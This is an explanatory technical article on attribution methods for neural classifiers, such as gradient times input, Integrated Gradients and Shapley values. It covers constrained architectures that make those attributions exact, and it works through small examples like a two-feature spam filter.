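# Explaining a classifier by combining post hoc attribution with a constrained network architecture

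## What attribution methods and constrained networks are

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might label an email "spam" or "ordinary", or a tissue sample "tumour" or "healthy". Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic units whose weights are learned in training. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every multiplication it performs, but there are often millions of them, and a doctor or loan officer can't tell from the list why an input got its class.

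A post hoc method explains the outputs of a classifier that has already been trained. A common kind produces an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature or intermediate unit contributed to an output. On an ordinary deep network these scores are often approximate, and they are hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Some researchers therefore build constrained networks, restricting the wiring, layer type or functional form so that the outputs are easier to explain. Much work combines post hoc explanation with constrained design, although the literature often presents them as rivals. In the combined approach, the constraint makes an attribution exact, makes it quick to compute, or ties it to a named unit, and a post hoc method then produces the scores.

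### A classifier with two features

Take a spam filter that receives two numbers about an email, the count of links (x₁) and the count of exclamation marks (x₂). These are its features. Between input and output sits one intermediate unit, which computes

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The −1 is a bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. The class "spam" gets the score h, and the class "ordinary" always gets the score 1. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. An email with two links and one exclamation mark has a spam logit of 2 and an ordinary logit of 1, which gives a 73% probability of spam.

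The gradient of the spam logit gives the rate at which the logit changes as each feature increases with the other held fixed. For this email, both rates are 1. For an email with no links or exclamation marks, both are 0 because the unit is below its threshold, so a small change in either feature doesn't affect the logit.

### Dividing the credit

How much of the logit of 2 comes from the links, and how much from the exclamation mark? The cheapest answer is gradient times input. Writing f for the logit, it gives feature i the score

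xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The links get a score of 2 and the exclamation mark gets 1. These add up to 3, one more than the logit, because the formula leaves out the bias. The gradient can also be zero for a feature that changed the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for the increase.

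Their alternative is Integrated Gradients. It requires a baseline, the reference input against which one measures contributions, such as an all-black image or, here, an email with no links and no exclamation marks. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the unit is off for the first third and on for the rest, so the average gradient is 2/3 for each feature. Multiplying this by each feature's change from the baseline gives attributions of 4/3 for the links and 2/3 for the exclamation mark. They add up to 2, which is the logit at the email minus the logit at the baseline. Attributions that add up to this difference satisfy completeness. Integrated Gradients has this property for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, by the fundamental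 theorem of calculus. Software approximates the integral with some 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, so the computed sum is also approximate, and its accuracy depends on the number of evaluations.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to split a joint payoff among players. One reveals the features in some order, keeping the unrevealed ones at the baseline, and notes how far each moves the logit when its turn comes. With the links first, they add 1 and the exclamation mark adds another 1. With the exclamation mark first, it adds nothing and the links add 2. Averaging over both orders gives 3/2 for the links and 1/2 for the exclamation mark. For d features the formula is

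φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the logit with only the features in S revealed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features. SHAP is the family of methods that estimates the value for larger inputs. Some of its members fill in the unrevealed features with values that are likely given the revealed ones, instead of using a baseline, and the results then differ whenever features correlate.

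The same email and classifier therefore yield three attributions, (2, 1), (4/3, 2/3) and (3/2, 1/2), all computed correctly, and theory doesn't determine which is best. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two smaller networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Each method also has a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only method that combines completeness and linearity with equal treatment of interchangeable features and a zero for features without effect. Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and always treats interchangeable features alike. The theorems don't conflict, because the Shapley value averages over many paths. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of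 zero, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

The baseline matters at least as much. If the spam filter's baseline is an email with one link and no exclamation marks, the baseline logit is still 0, but Integrated Gradients now gives 1 to each feature, which raises the exclamation mark's share of the credit from a third to half. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, saw the same shift in a network trained on simulated data, where one feature had an average value of 2 and contributed directly to the outcome. The feature's scores reflected its whole contribution when the baseline was zero, but only its departure from the average when the baseline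 was the average values. Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the disagreement among attribution methods comes from differences in what the methods measure, and less from differences in explanation quality.

Attribution methods can also score intermediate units. Conductance, an extension of Integrated Gradients that Sarpong and Commey describe, computes how much of the change in output from baseline to input flows through each unit in a layer. The scores in a layer again add up to the total change. In the spam filter, the unit h receives the full 2. This score is of little use while h has no known meaning. If the designer had trained h to detect "promotional tone", the score would measure the contribution of something a person can recognise.

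### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the classifier computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and call for measuring faithfulness by degree.

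Measuring those degrees takes further choices. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures:

- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts for a perturbed input and the change that occurs.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when only the supposedly important features remain. A small drop is good.
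- Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features alone disappear. A large drop is good.

For every pair of these measures, Shanklin and colleagues construct cases in which the two rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The spam filter shows the same problem. Setting the links to zero lowers the logit by 2, and setting the exclamation mark to zero lowers it by 1, as gradient times input predicts. Setting both to zero lowers it by 2, which Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value predict correctly but gradient times input does not. Which attribution is more faithful depends on which deletions one cares about, and completeness covers only deleting everything at once.

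In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) count an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effect of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training also prepared the model for the altered inputs. Without that preparation, a drop in the logit may only mean that the network behaves erratically on inputs unlike its training data.

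### What each constraint makes readable

The constraints below differ a great deal in how much of the network they touch.

| Constraint | What the designer fixes | What a post hoc method can read off |
|---|---|---|
| Additive form | The logit is a sum of separate functions, each of one feature or a small group | Each function's own contribution; with one feature per function, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree |
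| No bias terms | A ReLU network adds no constants | Gradient times input that sums exactly to the logit |
| Polynomial layers | Units multiply and add, with no kinks | The Integrated Gradients integral in exact form |
| Aligned weights | The whole network acts on each input as one matrix, which training pulls towards the input's own pattern | A contribution for each pixel, summing to the logit |
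| Small receptive fields | Each local score depends on one small patch of the image | The evidence from each patch |
| Named units | Some intermediate units stand for concepts or prototypes | A score for each concept or prototype |
| Wiring from prior knowledge | Connections exist only where, say, a gene belongs to a pathway | A score for each gene or pathway node |
| Band-pass filters | Each first-layer filter passes one range of frequencies | A score for each frequency band |

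Removing the bias from the spam filter gives an example of the second row. With h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the email's logit is 3, and gradient times input gives 2 and 1, which now add up to the logit. Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks without biases even though they are not linear, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they write that it is complete only for linear functions. Koenen and Wright note that gradient times input in such networks equals the attribution from DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the layers.

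Named units usually come from a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units the designer trains to match human-supplied labels. Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, has such a layer just before its output. Each logit is therefore the exact sum of one contribution per concept and a remainder that belongs to no concept. This holds even when a label is wrong or incomplete. For example, a unit labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender.

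Wiring is usually constrained with a mask. In P-NET, a cancer classifier described in *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*, the mask is a matrix that multiplies the weights and sets every connection without a known biological relationship to zero. Each gene node receives exactly three inputs (mutations, extra copies and lost copies of that gene), and the layers above it stand for pathways and processes from a public database. Biologists often call designs of this kind "visible neural networks". Band-pass filters restrict much less. As *EEGminer* (2021) explains, such a filter can be built as the difference between two low-pass filters, so its frequency band defines it completely, whereas an ordinary filter has a free weight at every time step.

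### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as parole or medical treatment, people should stop attaching explanations to black boxes and use models that are interpretable to begin with. Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if it is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in the domain.

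Part of Rudin's case concerns fidelity. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it. This objection applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves approximate models, and less to Integrated Gradients, which queries the classifier directly. Rudin also objects that an attribution heat map may highlight the same parts of a photograph as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", and does not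 show what the network does with those parts.

The other part is about accuracy. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) presents the usual case for black boxes, that a model chosen from an unrestricted set of functions can capture complex patterns. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences performed about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Rudin's explanation is that many models often fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. That is a conjecture, and the strongest evidence comes from tabular data. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training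 pictures and add up the similarities. These had come close to the accuracy of the networks they were based on.

Critics reply that the constraint often covers only part of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg respond to Rudin that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same tests as any post hoc explanation. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) give the example of attention, which takes a weighted sum over positions in a text. The weights are easy to read, but in the classic designs a recurrent network has already mixed information between positions, so a large weight on the fifth position need not mean that the fifth word mattered. They are equally critical of post hoc methods, few of which they find consistently faithful.

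The same reply applies to prototype networks. The prototype layer comes at the end of a deep image network, so a reader can follow the final sum of similarities but not how the earlier layers computed them from pixels. Rudin partly allows for this by describing a spectrum from fully transparent models to "lightly constrained" ones, and many constrained deep networks are closer to the second end. Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers particular attribution queries and does not make the whole model understandable. *EEGNet* (2016) presents a compact network for classifying brain recordings, with limited connections between layers so that people can read its filters as frequency bands and scalp patterns. The paper still uses DeepLIFT to find which features drove the decision on a single trial.

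## Proofs that a constraint makes an attribution exact

Exact Shapley values for an ordinary neural network are impractical to compute for all but small inputs. The task is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that theorists regard as harder than NP-hard problems. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) improves on brute force by sorting the sets of revealed features into groups. It computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on what the explained feature adds to the output in each group, and keeps splitting groups until the limits meet. For a linear model, the limits meet at the first step because a feature adds the same amount to every set. For a general network, the number of groups can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

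Computing an attribution exactly is usually feasible only when the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists decision trees, linear models and Gaussian processes among the models with such algorithms. A designer can also build a suitable structure into a neural network by giving it an additive form, removing its bias terms or using polynomial layers. Each of these constraints has been proved to make at least one attribution easy to compute exactly. The additive form does this for both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, while the other two constraints do it only for Integrated Gradients.

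### Additive models and the Shapley value

An additive model has the form

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

In a neural additive model (NAM), each fᵢ is a small neural network that takes only one feature as input and can learn a curve of almost any shape.

To compute a Shapley value, one needs v(S), the output when only the features in S are revealed. Suppose that the absent features take their values from records drawn at random from a dataset, whatever the revealed features are. This way of filling them in is called interventional, or marginal. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

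v(S) = c + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) over features in S + Σ E[fⱼ] over features outside S

where E[fⱼ] is the average of fⱼ over the dataset. Revealing feature i replaces E[fᵢ] with fᵢ(xᵢ) and leaves every other term alone. The change is the same whichever features came earlier, so averaging over all the orders gives

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ]

SHAP therefore returns each feature's own function, shifted by a constant. The height of each curve has to be set by convention anyway, because adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ leaves the model unchanged.

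With a fixed baseline x′ instead of random records, the same argument gives fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Integrated Gradients gives the same value because the gradient for xᵢ in an additive model depends only on xᵢ, and integrating it from x′ᵢ to xᵢ gives the change in fᵢ. The sum over 2ᵈ sets reduces to evaluating each function once and subtracting a stored constant.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a more general version of this result. To check it with standard software, they also trained an additive model on census data about travel and ran Kernel SHAP, an estimator that treats the model as a black box. The estimated scores for the feature they plotted fell almost exactly on the curve of that feature's function.

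### Correlated features

The derivation relies on drawing the absent features independently of the revealed ones. Such draws can produce impossible records, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. Observational SHAP, also called conditional SHAP, avoids these records by filling in values that are likely given the revealed features. But revealing one feature then also changes the distribution of the features correlated with it, so the other terms no longer stay constant.

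Bordt and von Luxburg work through the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If only x₁ is known, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁, so v({1}) = (1 + ρ)x₁. In the same way, v({2}) = (1 + ρ)x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂

and the mirror image for φ₂. Take ρ = 0.8 and the input (1, 0). The first feature gets 1.4 and the second gets −0.4, although the model adds exactly 0 for the second feature. Anyone who has seen x₁ = 1 expects x₂ to be about 0.8, and the negative score records that it came out lower.

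So interventional SHAP recovers an additive model no matter how strongly its features are correlated. Observational SHAP does so when the features are independent, but the example shows that it can fail when they are dependent.

Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Enouen and Liu (2025) argue in *INSTASHAP* that interventional filling-in overemphasises the model's algebra at the expense of the statistics of the data, and that it queries the model on inputs unlike any real ones. The second problem is much less serious for an additive model, because each function receives only one feature, so an odd combination of ordinary values never takes a function outside the range it was trained on. The first depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor asking what a credit model did with an applicant's income needs the interventional score, while someone asking what the income suggests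 about the applicant, including their other features, needs the conditional one.

### Splitting interactions

A sum of single-feature functions can't represent the product x₁·x₂. Designers often add functions of pairs or larger groups for this reason, and the Shapley value then has to divide each group's contribution. It does so equally:

φᵢ = Σ f_S(x_S) / |S|

The sum runs over all groups S that contain feature i, and f_S is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in S is revealed.

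The product x₁·x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Changing only one feature from its baseline value leaves the product at 0, so whichever feature changes second gets all 6. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 3. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages 3/2, and multiplying by 2 gives 3. For x₂, the average gradient is 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 3.

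This division loses information. The function 1.5x₁ + x₂ also gives attributions of 3 and 3 at this input, though it has no interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that individual Shapley values never show whether a model relies on separate effects or on complicated interactions. A feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions. In x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the first product adds ½ to the score of x₁ and the second subtracts ½.

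To fix this, they score groups of features as well as single features. Their n-Shapley values cover every group of up to n features, and they prove that with interventional filling-in these values recover any additive model whose groups have at most n members. With n = 2, the product above gets a score of 6 for the pair and 0 for each feature alone. This makes the explanation longer, since ten features have 45 pairs.

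Interactions among large groups of features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their estimator on checkerboard functions, whose output flips between 0 and 1 from one square to the next. They could measure a three-feature interaction precisely. They could also reliably detect a seven-feature interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples, and with too few samples the estimates included smaller interactions that did not exist. A model restricted to single features and pairs avoids this problem.

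### Training an additive model to return Shapley values

Enouen and Liu want conditional Shapley values, and when features correlate nobody can read these off an additive model trained in the usual way. Their method, InstaSHAP, changes the training. It builds on an older result that Shapley values solve a least-squares problem. One looks for a number per feature such that, for randomly chosen sets S, the numbers of the revealed features add up as closely as possible to v(S). A set of s features out of d gets a weight proportional to

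1 / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to match those two exactly.

An earlier method, FastSHAP, trains a network to output all these numbers for any input, and lets each number depend on every feature. InstaSHAP trains an additive model instead, in which the function for a group receives only the features in that group. Each training step goes as follows:

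1. Draw an input from the data and a random set S of revealed features, using the weights above.
2. Switch off every function whose group includes a hidden feature.
3. Compare the sum of the remaining functions with v(S), the output one would expect from the revealed features alone, and adjust the functions to reduce the squared error.

Ordinary training fits only the sum of the functions' outputs, so the function for a pair of features can learn part of the effect that belongs to each feature alone. Masking prevents this because the single-feature functions are regularly trained with the pair's function switched off. After training, a feature's Shapley value is the output of its own function plus an equal share of the output of each group function that includes it. One pass through the network gives the Shapley values of all features.

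Enouen and Liu illustrate the method with f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ and normally distributed features. At the input (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5 when the features are uncorrelated, and 0.7 and 0.5 when their correlation is 0.8. Their total falls from 2 to 1.2 because they sum to the output minus the average output, and the average rises from 0 to 0.8. The trained functions matched the formulas across correlations from 0 to 1.

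Exactness is a weaker claim here than for interventional SHAP on an additive model, because it holds only for the ideal solution of the training problem, which training only approaches. In practice, v(S) is also an estimate, from a second network trained on masked inputs. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP still estimated the true Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP did.

The additive restriction can cost accuracy. Enouen and Liu compared additive models with ordinary networks on three real datasets:

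| Task | Measure | Ordinary network | Additive, single features | Additive, with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes | Normalised squared error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% (up to three features) |
| Tree species on a plot of land | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% (up to five features) |
| Bird species in photographs, 200 classes | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% (one patch at a time) | 46.8% (3 × 3 patches) |

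On the bike data, much of the improvement comes from the interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day, since people ride at different times at weekends. A limited number of groups closed the gap completely on both tabular tasks. On the photographs, even blocks of nine patches left a gap of 18 percentage points, although Enouen and Liu say a better additive architecture might narrow it.

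Comparing a black box with a model built from single-feature functions has been proposed as a test of whether to trust SHAP on the black box. If the simpler model is as accurate, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy, and if it is less accurate, they are probably hiding interactions. The second inference seems sound to me as a warning, but the first is too generous. Two equally accurate models can compute different functions, so matching the black box's predictions is better evidence than matching its accuracy. The function x₁ + x₂ also passes the test perfectly, yet when its features are correlated, its conditional SHAP scores mix their contributions.

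### Networks without bias terms

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that removing the bias terms from a ReLU network makes gradient times input equal to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for every input feature.

The first concerns scaling. Multiply the input by a positive number α. A weight matrix passes the factor through, since W(αx) = αWx. So does ReLU, because a positive factor never changes the sign of a number, and so do average pooling and max pooling. A network F built only from these parts therefore satisfies

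F(αx) = αF(x)

A bias b would break this, because W(αx) + b differs from α(Wx + b).

The second step is to differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the left side gives α times the gradient at αx, and the right side gives α times the gradient at x. Dividing by α shows that the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along exactly this line, and the average of a constant is the constant:

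IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) dα = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Without its bias, the spam filter's unit is on all along the line from (0, 0) to the email at (2, 1), with a gradient of 1 for each feature. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (2, 1), the same as gradient times input. With a bias of −2, the output is 1. The gradient at the email is still 1 for each feature, so gradient times input gives (2, 1), which adds up to 3, 2 more than the output. But the unit is on only for the last third of the line, where 3α exceeds 2. The average gradient is therefore 1/3 for each feature, and Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), which adds up to 1, the same as the output.

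The theorem also covers functions with F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for a larger k. Their gradient grows in proportion to αᵏ⁻¹ along the line, so integrating it introduces a factor of 1/k. For x₁·x₂, k is 2. At (2, 3), gradient times input gives 6 to each feature, and multiplying by 1/2 gives the 3 found above.

These results do not extend to Shapley values. For example, the function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no bias. At (2, 1), both gradient methods give (2, −1), but the Shapley values from a zero baseline are (3/2, −1/2).

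Hesse and colleagues trained three bias-free networks, which they call 𝒳-DNNs, on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct category is among the network's five highest-ranked, from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a version of ResNet-50. In the ordinary networks, gradient times input differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average. Without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%, which comes from approximating the integral numerically. Computing gradient times input takes one gradient evaluation, while the numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients took about 128. In masking tests on ImageNet, the bias-free scores did as well as Integrated Gradients.

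The speed matters most when attributions are part of training, because penalising a network for relying on the wrong features means recomputing the attributions at every step. Hesse and colleagues tried this on health survey data, with a penalty that favoured relying on few features. They trained on only 100 records at a time to predict whether people would be alive ten years later. Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that samples its baselines, needed about 32 samples per step to match the bias-free network. With more samples it did slightly better, which they put down to their own method's fixed baseline and lack of biases. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they measured that 32 samples would take about 130 times as much computing time.

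The constraint also limits the functions a network can represent. An all-zero input gives every class a logit of zero, so the network can't favour the more common class when the input contains no evidence. Multiplying an input by a positive number never changes the predicted class. This is often desirable for photographs. The bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy on low-contrast images, while the ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy. But a spam filter with this constraint would have to put an email with twenty links and ten exclamation marks in the same class as one with two links and one exclamation mark.

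The zero baseline also means that a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. If an email has no links, that absence scores zero, even if it is the best sign that the email is ordinary. Hesse and colleagues warn that low scores for features near zero can mislead, and leave it to users to decide whether the speed is worth it for each application.

### Polynomial graph networks

In a ReLU network with biases, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and these places vary with the input, so no fixed number of evaluation points guarantees an exact integral. A polynomial's gradient has no such jumps, and if the polynomial's degree is known, a fixed number of points gives the exact integral.

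Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, apply this to graph neural networks, which classify data made of nodes and links, such as molecules with atoms as nodes. (The Aumann–Shapley attribution in the title is the one that Integrated Gradients computes.) They start from the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), in which each layer adds the numbers stored at a node's neighbours to the node's own and then transforms the result. Their variant, PolyGIN, replaces ReLU with

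z + θz²

where θ is learned. It also replaces the usual normalisation, which divides by statistics of the data, with multiplication by learned constants. APEX is their name for the combination of this network with an exact integration rule.

The number of evaluation points follows from the degree of the polynomial. Adding neighbours and multiplying by weights does not change the degree, and squaring doubles it. The inputs have degree 1, so after L blocks the logit has degree at most 2ᴸ, which is 8 for L = 3. Differentiating lowers the degree by one, to at most 7. Each feature changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree at most 7 in the position on the line.

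Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses m evaluation points and weights that integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. For degree 7, four points are enough. In general, the degree is at most 2ᴸ − 1, so the rule needs 2ᴸ⁻¹ points. In the simplest case, the product x₁·x₂, the gradient has degree 1, so a single point halfway along the line is enough. For the input (2, 3), that point is (1, 1.5), where the gradient is (1.5, 1). Multiplying each component by the matching input gives attributions of 3 and 3.

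Unlike the result for bias-free networks, this one holds for any baseline. It applies only to logits, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities is not polynomial. The number of points required doubles with every block. Feng and colleagues used four blocks, which required 8 points, but ten blocks would require 512, more than numerical Integrated Gradients normally uses. Repeated squaring can also make the numbers inside the network very large. The learned constants reduce this risk but don't remove it.

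PolyGIN came close to GIN in accuracy, averaged over ten training runs:

| Dataset | What the network predicts | GIN | PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | A node's role in an artificial graph | 97.29% | 96.43% |
| BBBP | Whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier | 89.90% | 89.85% |
| BACE | Whether a molecule inhibits the enzyme BACE-1 | 83.62% | 84.34% |
| Graph-SST2 | Whether a sentence is positive or negative | 90.95% | 90.23% |
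| Mutagenicity | Whether a molecule causes mutations | 81.78% | 80.98% |

The two networks had the same depth and almost the same number of weights. PolyGIN trained for longer on three of the datasets, with eight times as many passes through the data on Mutagenicity. With 8 points, the sum of PolyGIN's attributions matched the change in the logit to within rounding error, as the proof implies.

Feng and colleagues measured fidelity with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, scrambling node features instead of deleting them. APEX did better on both than five other methods, including GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, and Integrated Gradients with 50 points.

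That comparison tests the network and the attribution method together, so Feng and colleagues also ran all the methods on the same trained PolyGIN networks. Integrated Gradients with ordinary numerical integration then scored almost the same as APEX. The other methods did not improve substantially, and several got worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that the polynomial architecture alone does not necessarily improve other explanation methods. The similar scores of Integrated Gradients and APEX also suggest that removing the remaining integration error does little for fidelity when there is enough compute for 50 points. With the constraint, 8 evaluations give the same attribution, and there is no need to check whether the number of points was high enough.

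### What exactness leaves open

An exact attribution is the correct value of a precisely defined quantity, but that quantity may not be useful. An attribution can be exact even if the classifier doesn't work. Feng and colleagues note that a PolyGIN layer whose output weights are all zero satisfies the degree bound but destroys all information about the graph. Its attributions would still be exact, but they would all be zero.

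The user still has to choose the baseline. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), either method gives exact scores of 3 and 3 with a baseline of (0, 0), but 2 and 3 with a baseline of (1, 1). In interventional SHAP, the dataset that supplies the absent values serves as the baseline. For example, an applicant's income may get a high score relative to all applicants but a low score relative to those who got a loan.

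An exact score also doesn't show what a feature means. A postcode may carry information about income, and its exact score will include that information without identifying it. Adding up scores for a larger unit, such as all the features of an atom, keeps the total right but can hide opposing scores, since +5 and −5 sum to zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that exact integration does not guarantee agreement with what people know to be the right explanation. In BA-Shapes, a node's role depends on a house-shaped group of five nodes. In three examples they show, APEX gave positive scores to four nodes of the house and almost nothing to the fifth, the node being classified.

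Finally, the score may not be the information the user needs. Enouen and Liu give the example f(x) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the exact Shapley value of x₁ is 0 because the cosine is at its average. The cosine is also steepest there, so a small change in x₁ would move the output more than it would almost anywhere else. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs the whole curve, which can be plotted for an additive model. Finding which features are enough to determine the decision requires a separate algorithm, even for a NAM.

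## Image classifiers that add up evidence from each part of the input

Adding up a separate function of each pixel doesn't work well for classifying photographs, because a pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. If each function takes in more of the image, the logit still splits exactly into one score per location, but it is harder to tell which part of the image a score refers to.

### Class activation maps

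Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer holds a list of features at every position in a grid. The layer computes each position's features from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 × 3 positions, using the same weights everywhere. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced the dense layers at the end of several such networks with average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions, and one linear layer.

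Write fₖ(p) for feature k at position p and wₖ for its weight in the logit of some class. Leaving out the constant divisor from the averaging, the logit is

S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p) = Σₚ [ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p) ]

Swapping the order of the two sums gives one score for each position, and the grid of these scores is the class activation map. The scores add up to the logit because Zhou and colleagues set the bias of the last layer to zero. To display the map, they stretch the grid, which is 14 × 14 in two of their networks, to the size of the photograph.

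The change lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 88.6% to 87.8% for VGGnet and from 88.7% to 86.8% for GoogLeNet. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.7%, but adding two convolutional layers raised it to 79.1%. The maps were good at locating objects, even though the training labels gave only the category of each image.

Stretching the grid assumes that each position in the last layer corresponds to the same place in the photograph, but this may not be true. Each 3 × 3 layer makes a position depend on one more neighbour in every direction, and layers that shrink the grid widen this area faster, so a late position can depend on most of the image. The weights can also move information sideways. For example, a filter whose only non-zero weight is on the left-hand neighbour copies every value one position to the right, so ten such layers move the evidence ten positions. The scores would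 still add up to the logit, but the map would highlight the wrong place.

A trained network is unlikely to shift everything so neatly, but the exact sum doesn't rule it out. For this reason, Brendel and Bethge (2019) object in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that the relation between class activation maps and pixels is unclear. Vision transformers have a similar problem because they cut the image into patches and let all the patches exchange information through attention. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) note in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that it is unclear whether a position deep in such a network still represents the patch it started from.

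### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge solve this by limiting how much of the image can affect each position in the network. They took ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't combine information from neighbouring positions. Each position in the last convolutional layer then depends on a patch of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels, according to the version. A linear layer turns each patch's features into a score for every class, and the logit for a class is its average score over all patches.

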